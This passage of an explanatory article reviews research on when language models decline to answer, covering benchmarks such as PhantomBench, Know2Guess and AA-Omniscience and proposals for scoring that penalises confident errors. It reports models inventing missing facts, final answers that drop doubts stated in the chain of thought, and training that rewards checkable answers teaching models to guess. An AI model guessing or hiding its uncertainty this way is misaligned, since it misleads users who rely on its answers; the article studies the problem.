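The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, which much stronger models have since replaced. A small language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. Abstention varied widely between datasets, from nearly every question in one set of well-known unknowns to almost none in a set of medical questions called MediQ. Model size made little difference to average abstention across versions of Meta's Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion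 parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and the drop extended to maths and science, where it improved accuracy. When a question lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it and then solved the completed problem. Sometimes the chain of thought expressed doubt that the final answer left out. Allowing one of the models to reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

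To find the cause, the team examined Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The first two stages trained the model on example responses and then on preferences between pairs of responses. Both mostly improved abstention, though not on questions that lacked a necessary detail. The last stage rewarded the model when software could confirm that its answer was correct, and abstention fell. The researchers suspect that rewarding definite, checkable answers teaches a model to give definite answers to everything. They studied only two pairs of reasoning models and one series of training stages, so their results are better evidence about a possible cause than about how often current models answer when they should not.

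### Diseases and disasters that do not exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about things that do not exist, so any information a model supplied about them would be false. They made 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", for example. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Two readers found the invented terms and names about as plausible as rare real ones. The researchers later checked a sample with a web search and found that 4.6% did exist, but removing these did not change the findings.

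The researchers tested 23 models, six of them, all small open models, on the full set. Among these six, the share of responses that treated the invented item as real ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Google's Gemma 3 12B. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma gave a location in New York State and a second name for the disaster.

The wording of the question mattered a great deal. These are the shares of responses that treated an invented term as real, from a smaller set of technical terms:

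| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" | "Where was it discovered?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 27% |

(The questions in the headings are examples, because the researchers used several wordings of each.)

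Gemini 3.6 Flash usually gave the right response when the user asked whether a term existed, but it supplied a meaning for an invented term about four times in ten. People seldom ask whether something exists before they ask about it. For example, a doctor who has misread a disease's name will ask how to treat it. MYCIN would have handled this better by replying that it did not recognise the word.

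GPT-OSS, a reasoning model from OpenAI, gave fewer false answers when it reasoned more, contrary to the earlier finding. But its two rows may not cover the same questions, because the researchers counted only finished responses, and at the medium setting the model often ran out of space before finishing.

Invented terms are a useful test only if models respond to them as they do to real terms they have barely encountered, and there is some evidence that they do. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, abstention on invented terms correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare real terms, but at only 0.31 with abstention on common ones. PhantomBench therefore roughly indicates how a model will behave when it has a knowledge gap.

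Specialised training did not reliably help. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, treated 47% of invented medical terms as real, compared with 90% for the general model. But a medical version of Mistral did worse than the general model, at 76% compared with 67%, and so did a legal version on invented legal terms, at 90% compared with 64%.

Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often avoid the problem by searching the web first and finding nothing. This works well in practice for terms that do not exist, but it is less reliable for rare real terms, because the search may return a few poor matches. Some hospitals and government agencies may also not allow web searches for privacy reasons.

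A response that declines to answer can still contain errors. The researchers read 64 abstentions and found false statements about related subjects in 11 of them. One response, from Qwen 3 8B, correctly cast doubt on the Delta Air train crash but then described another incident, which the researchers marked as invented.

### Declining the right questions

The models that abstained most in PhantomBench also tended to decline more questions about common, real things. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that counts both needless abstentions and false answers. It has 960 answerable questions, taken from public collections covering trivia, science, medicine and other subjects, and 240 questions with no supportable answer.

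A program generated the unanswerable questions in three ways. Some are about an invented thing, such as who painted a mural in a made-up town. Some link plausible names in a relationship that no source supports. The rest leave out a detail needed for the answer, as in a question about which of two identical folders somebody moved. The test therefore combines invented subjects, as in PhantomBench, with incomplete questions, as in AbstentionBench.

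Nine open models had to answer, say they did not know, or refuse on policy grounds. The table shows results for four of them on the 1,080 questions the researchers set aside for testing. The last three columns are shares of the answerable questions.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92% | 48% | 46% | 6% |
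| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 94% | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 41% | 58% | 0% |

Qwen3 8B declined every unanswerable question but also more than a third of the answerable ones. Meng and colleagues rank Qwen3.5 9B first because their score counts both correct answers and correct abstentions.

Qwen3.5 was very good at declining questions that had no answer, but this score does not show how bad it was at declining questions whose answers it had not learned. Of the 448 answerable questions it failed to answer correctly, it declined 49 and answered the other 399 (89%) wrongly. Some of the questions were multiple choice, which may have encouraged guessing. The scoring would not have discouraged guessing, because it counts every abstention on an answerable question as a mistake, even if the model would have got the answer wrong.

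The high scores on unanswerable questions are also open to doubt. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on the words and word fragments in 120 development questions. On the test questions, it ranked an unanswerable question above an answerable one 98% of the time. Words such as "observatory" and "composer" were clues because the program that wrote the questions used them often. A language model might have picked up similar clues, and the researchers warn against taking a high score as proof that a model recognises what it does not know.

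### Facts the model has not learned

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures knowledge gaps more directly. Its AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 questions on subjects including business, law, health and software, and every question has an answer. The model cannot look anything up, so it should decline if it has not learned the answer.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines 16. Its hallucination rate is 24/40, or 60%, because it gave wrong answers to 24 of the 40 questions it did not get right. The share of its answers that are wrong is a different figure, 24/84, or 29%.

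The leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Each model's rate also depends on how much reasoning effort it is set to use.

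| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The figure for Carbon at medium effort comes from the firm's current leaderboard. It fits the finding that more reasoning can make models abstain less, but it is only one comparison.

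Rates can fall quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had reduced the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, without losing accuracy. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a different set of questions, because in October Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy, so it isn't necessarily a step back.

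A low hallucination rate is also not enough to make a model useful. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that can hardly have learned most of the facts tested, has one of the lowest rates at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test at maximum effort, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 12% of the questions wrong and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate would then be about 57%, close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra.

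The rate can also rise when a model answers more questions correctly. If the model in the example had correctly answered one of the 16 questions it declined, its rate would have risen from 24/40 (60%) to 24/39 (62%), because the same number of wrong answers would be divided by fewer failures. The rate is therefore best read alongside accuracy.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a two-part explanation. The first part concerns initial training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow patterns that the model can learn, but others, such as people's birthdays, do not. If a birthday appears only once in the training text, or never, the model has little to learn it from. The argument implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model will get at least about a fifth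 of the birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to decline in these cases. The second part of the argument is that developers have little incentive to do this, because most tests they use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none.

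Tests that count only correct answers reward guessing. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions. The first declines the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on them, gets 8 right and 32 wrong, and scores 68. A developer who keeps whichever version scores better will keep the one that guesses. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave this incentive to guess as its reason for creating AA-Omniscience. At the test's launch in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Older tests of diagnostic programs also failed to penalise wrong answers. In the comparison with DXplain, for example, 25 wrong diagnoses scored the same as none.

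The Tülu experiment supports the argument, because abstention fell at the stage that rewarded only correct answers. The argument does not explain why models differ so much. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all competed on the same kinds of test, yet the rates for their models range from 4% to 59%. The incentive to guess is real, but developers can evidently train a model to guess less if they want to.

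### Making the penalty match the confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how tests are scored. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score for answering is

p - (1 - p)k

This is above zero only when p/(1 - p) is greater than k. If the test sets the penalty at

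k = t/(1 - t)

then answering pays only when p is greater than t. The person who writes the test can therefore choose the level of confidence at which a model should start to answer.

With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 - (0.4 × 3) = -0.6, so it should decline. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 - (0.2 × 3) = 0.2, so it should answer. With t at 0, there is no penalty. This is ordinary scoring, in which guessing always improves the expected score. With t at 0.5, the penalty is 1 point, which matches the net score in AA-Omniscience if that score is right answers minus wrong ones.

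Kalai and colleagues also want the test's instructions to state the value of t. A model would then not have to infer how cautious it should be, and researchers could test it at several thresholds to see whether it becomes more cautious as the penalty rises.

The mathematics is much older than language models. In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow, who studied machines for reading printed characters, worked out the best rule for rejecting an unclear character. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for a rejection, the machine should reject whenever the probability that its best guess is correct is below 1 - d. Setting d to 1 - t gives the rule above. The new part of the proposal is to build this rule into the tests that developers compete on.

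One prominent ranking has already moved in this direction. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of a model's overall score, and a low hallucination rate makes up another 5%. The model with 60 right, 24 wrong and 16 declined would get 6 points out of 10 for accuracy and 2 out of 5 for avoiding hallucination, a total of 8. If it guessed on the 16 questions and got 4 right, its total would fall to 6.4, all of it for accuracy.

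### Wrong confidence and costly silence

The scoring rule assumes that a model can estimate its chance of being right. In Know2Guess, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy ranged from 42 to 57 percentage points across the four models in the table. Suppose a model is 80% confident in a group of answers, but only 55% of them are correct. With t at 0.75, it will answer and lose an average of 0.8 points per answer.

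A developer could use those losses to train the model to be less confident. That should help with questions like the ones in training, but it is less certain to help with unfamiliar subjects, where confidence training has sometimes failed to carry over, or with false answers that the model gives every time.

The rule also gives zero for declining, as if an abstention cost the user nothing. A doctor treating a patient with suspected meningitis has to choose a drug within hours, so an adviser that declines may do harm. If declining costs c points, answering pays when

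p > (k - c)/(1 + k)

With a penalty of 3 for an error and 1 for declining, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. No single value of t suits every use, and somebody has to decide how bad an error is compared with not answering. The choice hardly matters for trivia questions in a test, but a threshold that works well there could be much too low for questions about drug doses, or too high in an emergency.

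Meng and colleagues tested how much such choices affected their own ranking by counting an abstention on an unanswerable question as 0.5, 1 and then 1.5 times as much as a correct answer. The top three models stayed in the same order, but two of the weaker ones swapped places.

### Abstention that the prompt produces

The instructions a model receives can change how often it declines to answer without changing what it has learned. In Know2Guess, Llama 3 8B declined 11% of the unanswerable questions under the standard instructions and 73% under a shorter version, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 41% to 37%. Kirichenko and colleagues also made models abstain more often by adding a description of when to abstain, though they doubted that this improved the models' reasoning about uncertainty.

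Some of the abstentions may be a response to the format of the question. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false given a set of facts. They then repeated the test with "Unknown" as a third option. Every problem had a definite answer, but the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average. On the harder of the two problem sets, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell from 62% to 23%.

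The models chose the option almost as often when the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean". One response included the explanation that "Cerulean" was "a placeholder for uncertainty". Adding the option to multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and other subjects had little effect.

Ling and colleagues argue that the extra option triggers these abstentions, and that the models could have answered. When they removed the option and asked the same problems again, the models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a model can solve some of the problems and guesses on the rest, a score of 66% means it can solve only about 32% of them (32% plus half of the remaining 68% is 66%). It would have had good reason to decline the others. The models had also scored about 79% on the full set of problems,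 so they were choosing "Unknown" more often on the ones they found difficult. Under the scoring rule with t at 0.75, a model that is 66% confident should decline.

When the researchers asked whether the model had been unable to solve a problem or the problem had no answer, the models gave the second explanation at least 94.6% of the time. Every one of those problems had an answer, so a user who received that explanation might stop looking too soon.

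The effect seems to come largely from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In Google's Gemma 4 family, this training made the smaller models choose "Unknown" much more often, but it made little difference in the versions with 26 and 31 billion parameters. The three commercial models were all small, inexpensive versions, so the largest current models may be less affected.
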